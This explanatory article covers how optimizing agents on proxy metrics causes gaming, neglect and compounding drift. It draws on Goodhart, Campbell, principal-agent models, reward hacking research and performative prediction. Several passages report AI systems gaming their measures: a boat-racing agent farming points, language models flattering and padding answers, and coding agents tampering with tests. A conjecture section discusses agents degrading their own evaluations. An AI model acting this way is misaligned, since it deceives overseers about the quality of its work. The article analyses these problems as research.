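# Second-order effects of optimizing agents on measured metrics, and how they compound

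## What happens when an agent is optimized on a measure

Optimizing an agent on a measure means changing the agent so that a number computed from its behavior goes up. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. In artificial intelligence the word usually means a program that takes an action, observes the result and picks its next action. The number, or metric, might be a test score, a click rate or a user rating. People seldom want it for its own sake. A school wants educated pupils but counts exam passes because education is harder to measure. A measure that stands in for the true goal is called a proxy.

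AI developers do much of this optimizing through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Because asking people to mark every answer would be slow and expensive, developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers by itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual assumption that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference x between the two answers' rewards, through the function 1/(1 + e^−x). An answer that scores one point higher than another would then have a 73 percent chance of being preferred.

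Developers also use automatic graders, which are programs that score the agent's work. Some apply a fixed check, such as whether the final answer matches the known solution. Others are language models instructed to evaluate the work.

All of these measures lose information. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes them as lossy compression because they give many different behaviors the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can score equally.

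### First-order and second-order effects

Suppose a company puts an AI agent on its support desk to solve customers' problems and scores it on tickets closed. Before training, the agent closes 60 of every 100 tickets and solves the customer's problem in 55. After training, it closes 80 and solves the problem in 60.

The rise in closures is the first-order effect, the change in the measure that the company set out to produce. Any other change the training causes is a second-order effect, whether in the agent, the measure, the customers or other agents on the same desk. If the agent closes complaints without reading them, customers may stop writing or write repeatedly. Tickets wrongly marked as solved may be used to train the next version of the agent. Some second-order effects are welcome. For example, an agent that learns the product in order to close tickets may also write better help pages.

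Metric gaming is raising the measure in ways that do not serve the true goal, as when an agent closes a ticket while the customer still needs help. When an AI system games a training reward or an automatic grader, researchers call it reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes reward hacking as taking shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but defeat its purpose.

Neglect is a loss of effort or quality on goals that the measure leaves out, and it requires no trickery. The support agent used to tell the engineers about recurring faults, but it stops because reporting a fault doesn't close a ticket. Decades ago, the sociologist Peter Blau found something similar in a government employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases handled, interviews became quick and useless. Rating them by the number of people placed in jobs led staff to concentrate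 on the easiest cases and neglect the people who most needed the service. Economists study this as the problem of how a worker divides effort among several tasks when only some of them pay.

The proxy gap is how much more the measure has risen than the true goal, on a common scale. On the support desk closures rose by 20 points and solved problems by 5, so the gap is 15. The company is still better off than before, by five customers in a hundred, but the closure figure overstates the improvement fourfold. (Wang and colleagues use the same term for the true reward minus the proxy reward on a single answer, which reverses the sign.)

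Computing the gap requires a held-out measure as well as the closure count. A held-out measure tracks the true goal, and the agent is not optimized on it and cannot see it. One example is phoning a random sample of customers a week later. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how researchers do this for language models. A single grader marks answers against a list of criteria during training. Afterwards, a panel of three stronger models from different companies marks the same answers against the same list, counting a criterion as met only if all three agree. Since the prompts, criteria and scoring formula are identical, any difference between the two totals comes from the graders.

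The panel is fallible, and the paper treats it that way. The panel's members agree with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another. If the list of criteria omits something important, both graders will miss it, so comparing them can reveal that an agent is gaming the grader but not that it is neglecting something the criteria leave out.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case of gaming. The company was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its laps to hit them just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed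 into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

One game shows that gaming can happen, but not how often. It is also gaming in its simplest form, because the boat had no customers who could change their habits and its circling did not alter the rules of the next race. Ten years later, Wang and colleagues reported the same pattern in large language models, where it appears as padded answers, flattery, invented reasoning and, in agents that write software, interference with the tests.

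### Goodhart and Campbell

The worry is older than AI. In 1970, economists at the Bank of England, including Charles Goodhart, found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank took this as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending and using interest rates to control the money supply instead. Within a couple of years of the change in 1971, the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred to watch, but it held up for narrow money. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, attributed much of the breakdown to the new system, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive interest rates. In other countries too, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had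 chosen as its indicator.

In a half-joking footnote to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that any pattern economists have observed in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more famous version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

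At about the same time, the American social scientist Donald Campbell was writing about how to evaluate government programs. Campbell's law contains two claims. The first, which resembles Goodhart's, is that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that heavy use also makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track.

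Pressure to raise police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, can distort both the statistic and the sentences offenders receive. A department can raise its rate by not recording complaints until it has solved them. In his field research, Jerome Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many such burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. An honest recount would correct the clearance rate but leave those sentences unchanged.

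Campbell conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he thought some indicators, including the census and the cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively immune. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says Campbell was looking at people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was looking at predictions that fail once the rules change. On the support desk, Goodhart's remark would mean that closures no longer predict solved problems, and Campbell's second claim would mean that the support itself gets worse.

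### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither remark includes a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. *New paper* (2018), a summary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, illustrates each by treating height as a proxy for basketball skill.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of a top scorer's lead over the mean is error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

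The amount of harm depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same model and finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that the regressional variant is Goodhart's law. This objection has some merit, since choosing players by height doesn't change the relation between height and skill. Still, anyone who reads the winning score as an estimate of the goal will expect a better result than they get.

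In the extremal variant, pushing the measure very high leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The boat race fits this variant best, because points and progress go together for a boat that follows the course, but training moved the agent to a part of the game where they don't.

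The causal variant arises when a measure and a goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller has made this mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen in language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favor length, and training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The problem can arise even when the planner has not misunderstood anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind-speed model that is accurate until somebody uses it to build so many windmills that the wind changes.

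The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own goals, who knows which measure is used and manipulates it. For example, aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to this variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded it because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. Models can now do this. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers models that exploit a judge's biases and agents that tamper with the tests they have to pass.

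These mechanisms often operate together, but their lasting effects differ. Averaging several independent measurements reduces random error, but it won't stop customers who have learned to file every complaint three times from doing so next month.

### Accumulating and compounding

That makes it necessary to look beyond a single round. A round is one cycle of optimizing, acting and measuring, such as a training run, a model release or an agent's turn in a long task. Drift is a change in the proxy gap, or in the agent's behavior, that builds up over rounds. A simple recurrence separates the gap that each round creates from the gap that it inherits:

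g(t+1) = r g(t) + s

Here g(t) is the proxy gap after t rounds, s is the new gap that each round adds, and r is the carry-over factor, the share of one round's gap that passes into the next. On the support desk, s might come from new kinds of premature closure that the agent finds in each training run. If supervisors eliminate half of the old kinds before the next run, r is 0.5, and if all of them survive, r is 1. The factor can exceed 1 if wrongly closed tickets go into the training data as examples of success and the next version produces even more of them.

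Starting from zero, with s = 2 points per round, the gap develops as follows:

| Rounds completed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 51.9 |

For any r other than 1, the gap after t rounds is g(t) = s(1 − r^t)/(1 − r). When s is 2 points and r is 0.5, the gap levels off at s/(1 − r), or 4 points, even though the agent finds new ways to game the measure in every round. When r is 1, the gap accumulates, growing by 2 points each round and reaching 20 after ten rounds. When r is 1.2, the gap compounds, with each round adding more than the one before. The tenth round alone adds about 10 points, which brings the gap to about 52.

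A growing gap therefore doesn't prove compounding. With r = 0.9, the gap is 13 points after ten rounds and still growing toward a ceiling of 20. Compounding is even harder to detect in short studies. After three rounds, carry-over factors of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give gaps of 5.4, 6.0 and 6.6 points, so a measurement error of one point would hide the difference between a gap that will level off and one that will grow faster and faster. A more informative test sets s to zero, so that no fresh gap is added, and continues the rounds. The existing gap then shrinks toward zero if r is below 1, stays the same if r is 1, and keeps growing if r is above 1.

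The recurrence is an illustrative aid for interpreting experiments and field studies, and it was not fitted to them. It holds r and s constant, although better graders may lower both and more capable agents may raise them. Formal feedback models instead calculate how one round's decisions change the next round's data. The recurrence also has no upper limit. On a 100-point scale, a gap that compounds at r = 1.2 would pass 100 in the fourteenth round, which is impossible, so its growth must eventually slow even if nobody intervenes.

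## Models of effort: why unmeasured goals are neglected

The recurrence in the previous section takes s, the new gap that each round adds, as given. Models of effort explain where some of that gap comes from. In these models, an agent divides limited time or attention among several goals, only some of which are measured.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard model, drawing on the controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed salary.

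In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. The worker does some unmeasured work even without a bonus. Let d be the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If the measure is exact, the best bonus rate is

bonus rate = B₁ − d B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort is worth to the employer. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and d is 0.6, the best rate is 0.4. At d = 1 it is zero. If the two tasks make each other easier, d is negative and the best rate is above 1. Random error in the measure makes the worker's pay riskier, which for a risk-averse worker is a further reason for a weaker bonus.

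Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can beat any bonus. In their example, a building contractor divides working hours between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and being careful and helpful, which the homeowner can't. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided, so a homeowner who pays a fixed wage can ask for the best mix. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to spend all the hours on finishing on time. If a job done with no care is worthless, the best bonus is zero. This conclusion depends on the contractor being indifferent between the tasks, since someone who took pride in careful work would not abandon it for a few dollars.

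In the model, an employer who can split a job in two does best by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks in the other.

### A test in five factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the model in five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Management did not normally know which worker had made a faulty unit. The researchers offered workers an output bonus worth about 40 percent of base pay and hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit. Across 126 workers, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent.

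Almost all of this came from workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29 percent and their defect rate by 97 percent. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 percent more, with no statistically significant change in defects. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also found a significant trade-off only for flat-wage workers. Piece-rate workers probably responded less because they were already producing close to their limits. If so, adding a second incentive of the same kind causes less distortion than the first.

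Earlier studies had mostly found weak trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues point out that in many of them the employer could detect and penalize bad work. Windshield installers on piece rates, for example, had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. The factory result therefore applies best where nobody checks quality.

### An AI agent with a fixed budget

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the model to AI agents. It starts from four axioms: the quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has a finite budget of effort, such as computation. A fifth axiom concerns tools and matters only for a later result.

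The agent divides its budget as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. Suppose the developer values a quality at w and the evaluation rewards it at v. The effective weight, which governs the agent's behavior, is

- λv + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang use the term "alignment gap" for λ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's own priorities, drives the agent. Despite its name, λ is not a proxy gap. They propose estimating it by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

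Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally valued qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first quality, with a reward weight of 1. With λ at 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent shifts effort until another unit would add the same amount to its weighted sum whichever quality it went to. This happens when the first quality receives four times as much effort as the second, or 80 units and 20.

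| Alignment gap λ | Effort on measured / unmeasured quality | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 / 1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |

At a gap of 0.5, measured quality is 26 percent higher than under an even split, but total value is 5 percent lower. At a gap of 0.9, total value is 23 percent lower. These losses come entirely from neglect, since no gaming is involved.

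Proposition 1 generalizes the example. If λ is above 0 and the evaluation doesn't measure at least one quality, the agent puts no more effort into any unmeasured quality than it would under the ideal division, and strictly less whenever the agent's division and the ideal one both give every quality some effort. Total value is then below the maximum.

The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − λ for unmeasured qualities and higher for measured ones. Suppose the agent gave an unmeasured quality more effort than the ideal. Because returns diminish, the last unit of effort there would achieve less than in the ideal division. To keep its weighted returns equal, the agent would then have to put more than the ideal effort into every other quality too, which would exceed its budget.

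The argument is sound, but Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal one that divides the same budget perfectly, not with the agent as it was before training. A 5 percent loss in the example is therefore a shortfall from the best possible result, and the developer may still have gained by training. On the support desk described earlier, training made the agent better at solving problems. Wang and Huang's model can't represent that improvement because its budget is fixed and λ = 0 is already optimal. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker can respond to a bonus by working harder overall, so the model includes a benefit to weigh against the distortion.

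### Predicting which qualities suffer

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, D. In the example with λ = 0.5, D is 1 for the measured quality and 0.5 for the unmeasured one. Developers can often compute how strongly a reward model responds to each quality. If they also estimate λ and how much they value each quality, they could rank the qualities at risk before releasing an agent. If a reward model's weight relative to real importance is higher for pleasing the user than for accuracy, the index predicts flattery.

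Wang and Huang also state that a measured quality receives too much effort if D is above 1 and too little if D is below 1. This does not hold in their own model. In the example, the measured quality has a D of exactly 1, yet its effort rises from 50 to 80. If the reward weight is cut to 0.5, D falls to 0.75 and effort still rises from 50 to 69. Whether a quality receives too much effort depends on how its D compares with those of the other qualities, because they all draw on the same budget. The index is still useful as a relative measure, which is how the flattery prediction uses it.

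### When effort is shared, and when the budget grows

Effort on one quality often helps another. Careful reasoning, for example, can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap weakens the distortion, but argue that the distortion persists as long as the overlap is imperfect.

In the two-quality example, a small overlap between the qualities doesn't reduce the loss, but a larger one does. Suppose each unit of effort on one quality also counts as 0.2 units toward the other. At an alignment gap of 0.5, the agent moves 95 of its 100 units to the measured quality, and total value is still 5 percent below the best possible. The extra shift in effort cancels the benefit of the overlap. If each unit counts as 0.5 units toward the other quality, the agent moves all its effort, but the unmeasured quality is only 18 percent below its ideal level and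 total value only 1.4 percent below. Raising the alignment gap to 0.9 does no further harm, because the agent has no effort left to move.

The distortion can even disappear. If effort on the measured quality helps the unmeasured one at a rate of 0.5, but effort on the unmeasured quality doesn't help the measured one, then the ideal division also puts all 100 units into the measured quality, and the developer loses nothing by measuring only that one.

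Something like this may have happened in an Indian experiment on teachers' pay. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) found that pupils in schools with bonuses scored higher on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and did better in subjects that carried no bonus. They interpreted this as evidence of positive spillovers. Whether incentives help or harm unmeasured work is thus an empirical question, and the answer can differ between workplaces.

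With square-root returns, a larger budget doesn't change how the agent divides its effort. At a gap of 0.5, an agent with 400 units still splits them 80/20. Both qualities are double what they were with 100 units, and the loss stays at 5 percent. The unmeasured quality reaches 8.94, which is higher than the 7.07 that a perfectly aligned agent would achieve with 100 units. A more capable agent can therefore neglect a goal relative to what it could do and still serve it better than its predecessor did. The split depends on the assumed returns, however. If returns on the measured quality run out sooner, as on a test where the agent already scores close to full marks, more of the additional effort goes to the unmeasured one.

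### More tools, less coverage

Modern agents use tools such as search engines, code interpreters and databases. Wang and Huang's fifth axiom is that the number of qualities worth checking grows with the number of pairs of tools, because an agent can use each tool correctly and still combine them badly. An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to check, where α is the share of pairs that interact.

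If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, as Proposition 2 assumes, the share of qualities covered falls toward zero as tools are added (parts (a) and (b)). For example, if every pair of tools interacts and the developer can pay for two checks per tool, 5 tools give 15 qualities and 10 checks, or 67 percent coverage. Coverage falls to 19 percent with 20 tools and 4 percent with 100.

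Part (c) claims that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of incompleteness. Wang and Huang cite Proposition 1 for this step as if it showed that distortion rises with the share of qualities left unmeasured, but it shows only that some distortion exists whenever any quality is left unmeasured.

The missing step is false in the square-root example. If there are 100 equally valued qualities instead of two, with one still measured, the reward weight still 1 and the alignment gap still 0.5, coverage falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, but the loss of total value shrinks from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. The loss shrinks because the evaluation draws effort toward only one of the 100 qualities and doesn't change the balance among the other 99. If the reward weight on the measured quality also rises to 100, the agent spends 99 percent of its effort on that quality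 and the loss reaches 80 percent. So low coverage is dangerous when the few things measured carry heavy rewards, and Proposition 2 includes no assumption about how those rewards change as tools are added.

Having one evaluator judge the whole job could solve the coverage problem if its score weighted every quality correctly. Wang and Huang object that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator. But the developer's objective in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a score with the same weights would cause no distortion. The difficulty is getting those weights right, which an evaluator giving a single score may do well or badly.

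Wang and Huang propose a direct test that gives the same base model progressively larger sets of tools and tracks the qualities the evaluation omits. Each of these qualities would need a held-out measure.

### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed evaluation. Wang and Huang also consider agents that make the evaluation worse, though they label this part of their work conjecture. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent shifts effort toward what the evaluation covers, and in the Campbell regime, it spends part of its budget on making its work harder to assess.

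Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent switches from doing the work to weakening the evaluation at some threshold of capability. An agent with little effort available gains most by doing the work. As its available effort grows, returns on the work diminish, and at some point it may gain more by weakening the evaluation. Past the threshold, a more capable agent could leave the developer worse off, even though its objective had not changed. Wang and Huang assume that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and they have not shown that the net benefit of weakening it behaves regularly enough for a single threshold to exist.

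Agents have tampered with the tests they had to pass, which is some evidence for the behavior itself. But such incidents don't establish that there is a threshold, or that effort shifts for the reason in the model.

### When neglect destroys value

In the square-root example, the worst outcome is that the agent puts no effort into the unmeasured quality, which reduces total value by 29 percent. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies agents that can do more damage because they can use up things that already exist.

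In the model, the world has several attributes that people value, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent optimizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

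One of their examples is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy consists of only revenue and engagement quality. Optimization raises the proxy throughout, but it raises the total only until all four attributes reach 5, where the total is 20, the highest possible. The agent continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which leaves a total of about 14.1.

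Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the final loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Pushing any attribute far enough must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When the first condition holds, it is typically because each attribute brings diminishing benefits or takes more and more resources to increase. The second condition doesn't hold for Wang and Huang's agent, which can withhold effort from a quality but can't push it below zero.

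They also analyze two remedies. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when overall value does. Alternatively, people can regularly replace the proxy with one built from the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Without the assumption about waste, the safest policy is to switch the agent off at once. Both remedies demand a lot of the designer. In the recommender example, the designer left out well-being because it was hard to measure, and someone would still have to judge when it had become the priority.

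### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A designer might be able to choose an incomplete proxy that is safe to optimize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that they rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing it can never lower the true reward.

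"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but the robot may still ignore the kitchen, so an unhackable proxy can permit neglect.

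The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random, because it can then rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the useless case where one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless two non-constant functions of this kind increase in the same direction, some small change in behavior raises one and lowers the other, and an agent with enough freedom can make that change.

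Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof left unstated, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. If they do, two rewards can only agree or disagree completely. The correction excludes an unusual case and doesn't change the main conclusion.

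*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a good one should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackable proxies are often not hacked. In earlier experiments they cite, optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

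### How much a safe objective must specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make a proxy safe for an extremely capable agent. They consider objectives that score outcomes, not the actions that produced them. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold, which is no higher than what an agent would achieve by acting without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but does little harm.

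Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information, in bits:

bits ≥ D / p

Here D (not the distortion index) measures how far the safety threshold lies above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective, and p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The value of p matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify a long list of safe alternatives.

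For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also permits far smaller figures. If the best outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, then D is 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The claim that a safe objective is out of reach therefore depends on D and p, which nobody has estimated for a real system. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes with identical values, but people usually generalize much more flexibly.

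Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of letting the agent maximize the proxy, they penalize it for moving away from its uninformed starting behavior. For any amount of information, however small, there is then some proxy and some level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than its uninformed baseline. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Limited capability can therefore make an imperfect proxy useful, just as stopping the recommender early would have left it with a total near 20. A developer can't find the stopping point from the theorem alone and needs some independent view of the true goal, such as a held-out measure.

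### One choice, many rounds

Almost all of these models describe a single decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker chooses a level of effort once. In their earlier continuous-time version, the best contract leads the worker to keep that level constant. Wang and Huang list a multi-period model as future work. Marklund and colleagues fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment and leave continual updating to future work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people revise the proxy over time, but they assume these people can see the state of the world correctly, whatever the agent has done to it.

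Repeating the effort example shows that these models don't make the proxy gap compound. At an alignment gap (λ) of 0.5, measured quality ends up 26 percent above its level under an even split and total value 5 percent below, a proxy gap of about 32 percentage points. If the developer runs the same optimization ten times with the same weights and budget, the agent chooses 80/20 every time and the proxy gap stays at 32 points. If each round instead makes the agent more responsive to the evaluation, the proxy gap widens, reaching 63 points at λ = 0.9, but it can never exceed 71, its value at λ = 1. For it to compound, neglect in one round would have to change the next round's inputs, such as the training data, the reward weights or the people who supply the ratings, and these models hold all of those fixed.

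## Models of feedback: when small distortions grow

In a feedback model, one round can change the data, the rewards or the people who check the work in the next round, so the model can show whether a small distortion dies out, levels off or grows.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on the results.

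Their central idea is the distribution map, D(θ). It takes the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and gives the distribution of data that results once the bank uses that model. In repeated retraining, the bank deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to them, deploys that one and starts again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

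Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, the error score that training minimizes. Smoothness, β, is the fastest the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

The proof traces a change in the parameters through one round of retraining. Moving the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the loss has curvature at least γ, the best-fitting parameters then move by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, every retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. The ratio corresponds to the carry-over factor in the earlier recurrence, but it is an upper bound and applies to the distance from the stable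 model, not to the proxy gap.

Suppose that 10 percent of borrowers default when the bank makes no predictions, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the ratio is 0.5. The first model predicts 10 percent, but 15 percent of borrowers default. The second predicts 15 percent, but 17.5 percent default. The predictions eventually settle at 20 percent, where they match the actual default rate.

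The bank's measure improves each round, with the error falling from 5 points to 2.5 and eventually to zero. But borrowers do worse each round, and in the end the predictions cause half of all defaults. A stable model's predictions match the data they helped to create, but those data may reflect a bad outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that under similar conditions the stable model is close to the model with the lowest error after deployment. This result still concerns only prediction error. In one of their examples, a biased coin's chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, the stable model correctly forecasts 75 percent heads. The model with the lowest error forecasts 83 percent, but heads then come up only 77 percent of the time. Its error is lower because the inflated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

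If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate, the rate in the lending example would go from 22 to 36, 54, 74 and 99 percent, and would stop only when everybody defaulted. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, so retraining flips the forecast between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic forecast that emptied every road it marked as busy would behave this way. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each of their three conditions, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that the guarantee needs all three.

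Retraining can settle even when this condition isn't met, however. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using the records of 18,357 people. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter, and failed to settle when they were easy to alter. In another version, the lender adjusted the model by one small step per round. None of the settings met the theoretical condition, but the model still settled in those where applicants reacted less strongly to it. The applicants' reactions came from a formula, so the simulation tests the mathematics but doesn't show how strongly real borrowers would react.

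*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. This helps, for example, in a simple linear case where people overreact against the forecast, so that each point of deviation produces 1.2 points in the opposite direction. Retraining on the latest round alone makes the swings grow by 20 percent a round. Pooling the last two rounds equally makes them shrink by about 23 percent a round, because opposite errors partly cancel. If people instead move 1.2 points in the same direction as the forecast, pooling slows the growth to about 13 percent a round, and no average of past rounds can stop it.

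Strong convexity is the hardest condition to satisfy in current AI, since a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, because a borrower reacts to an interest rate and never sees the parameters.

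### Patrols that create their own records

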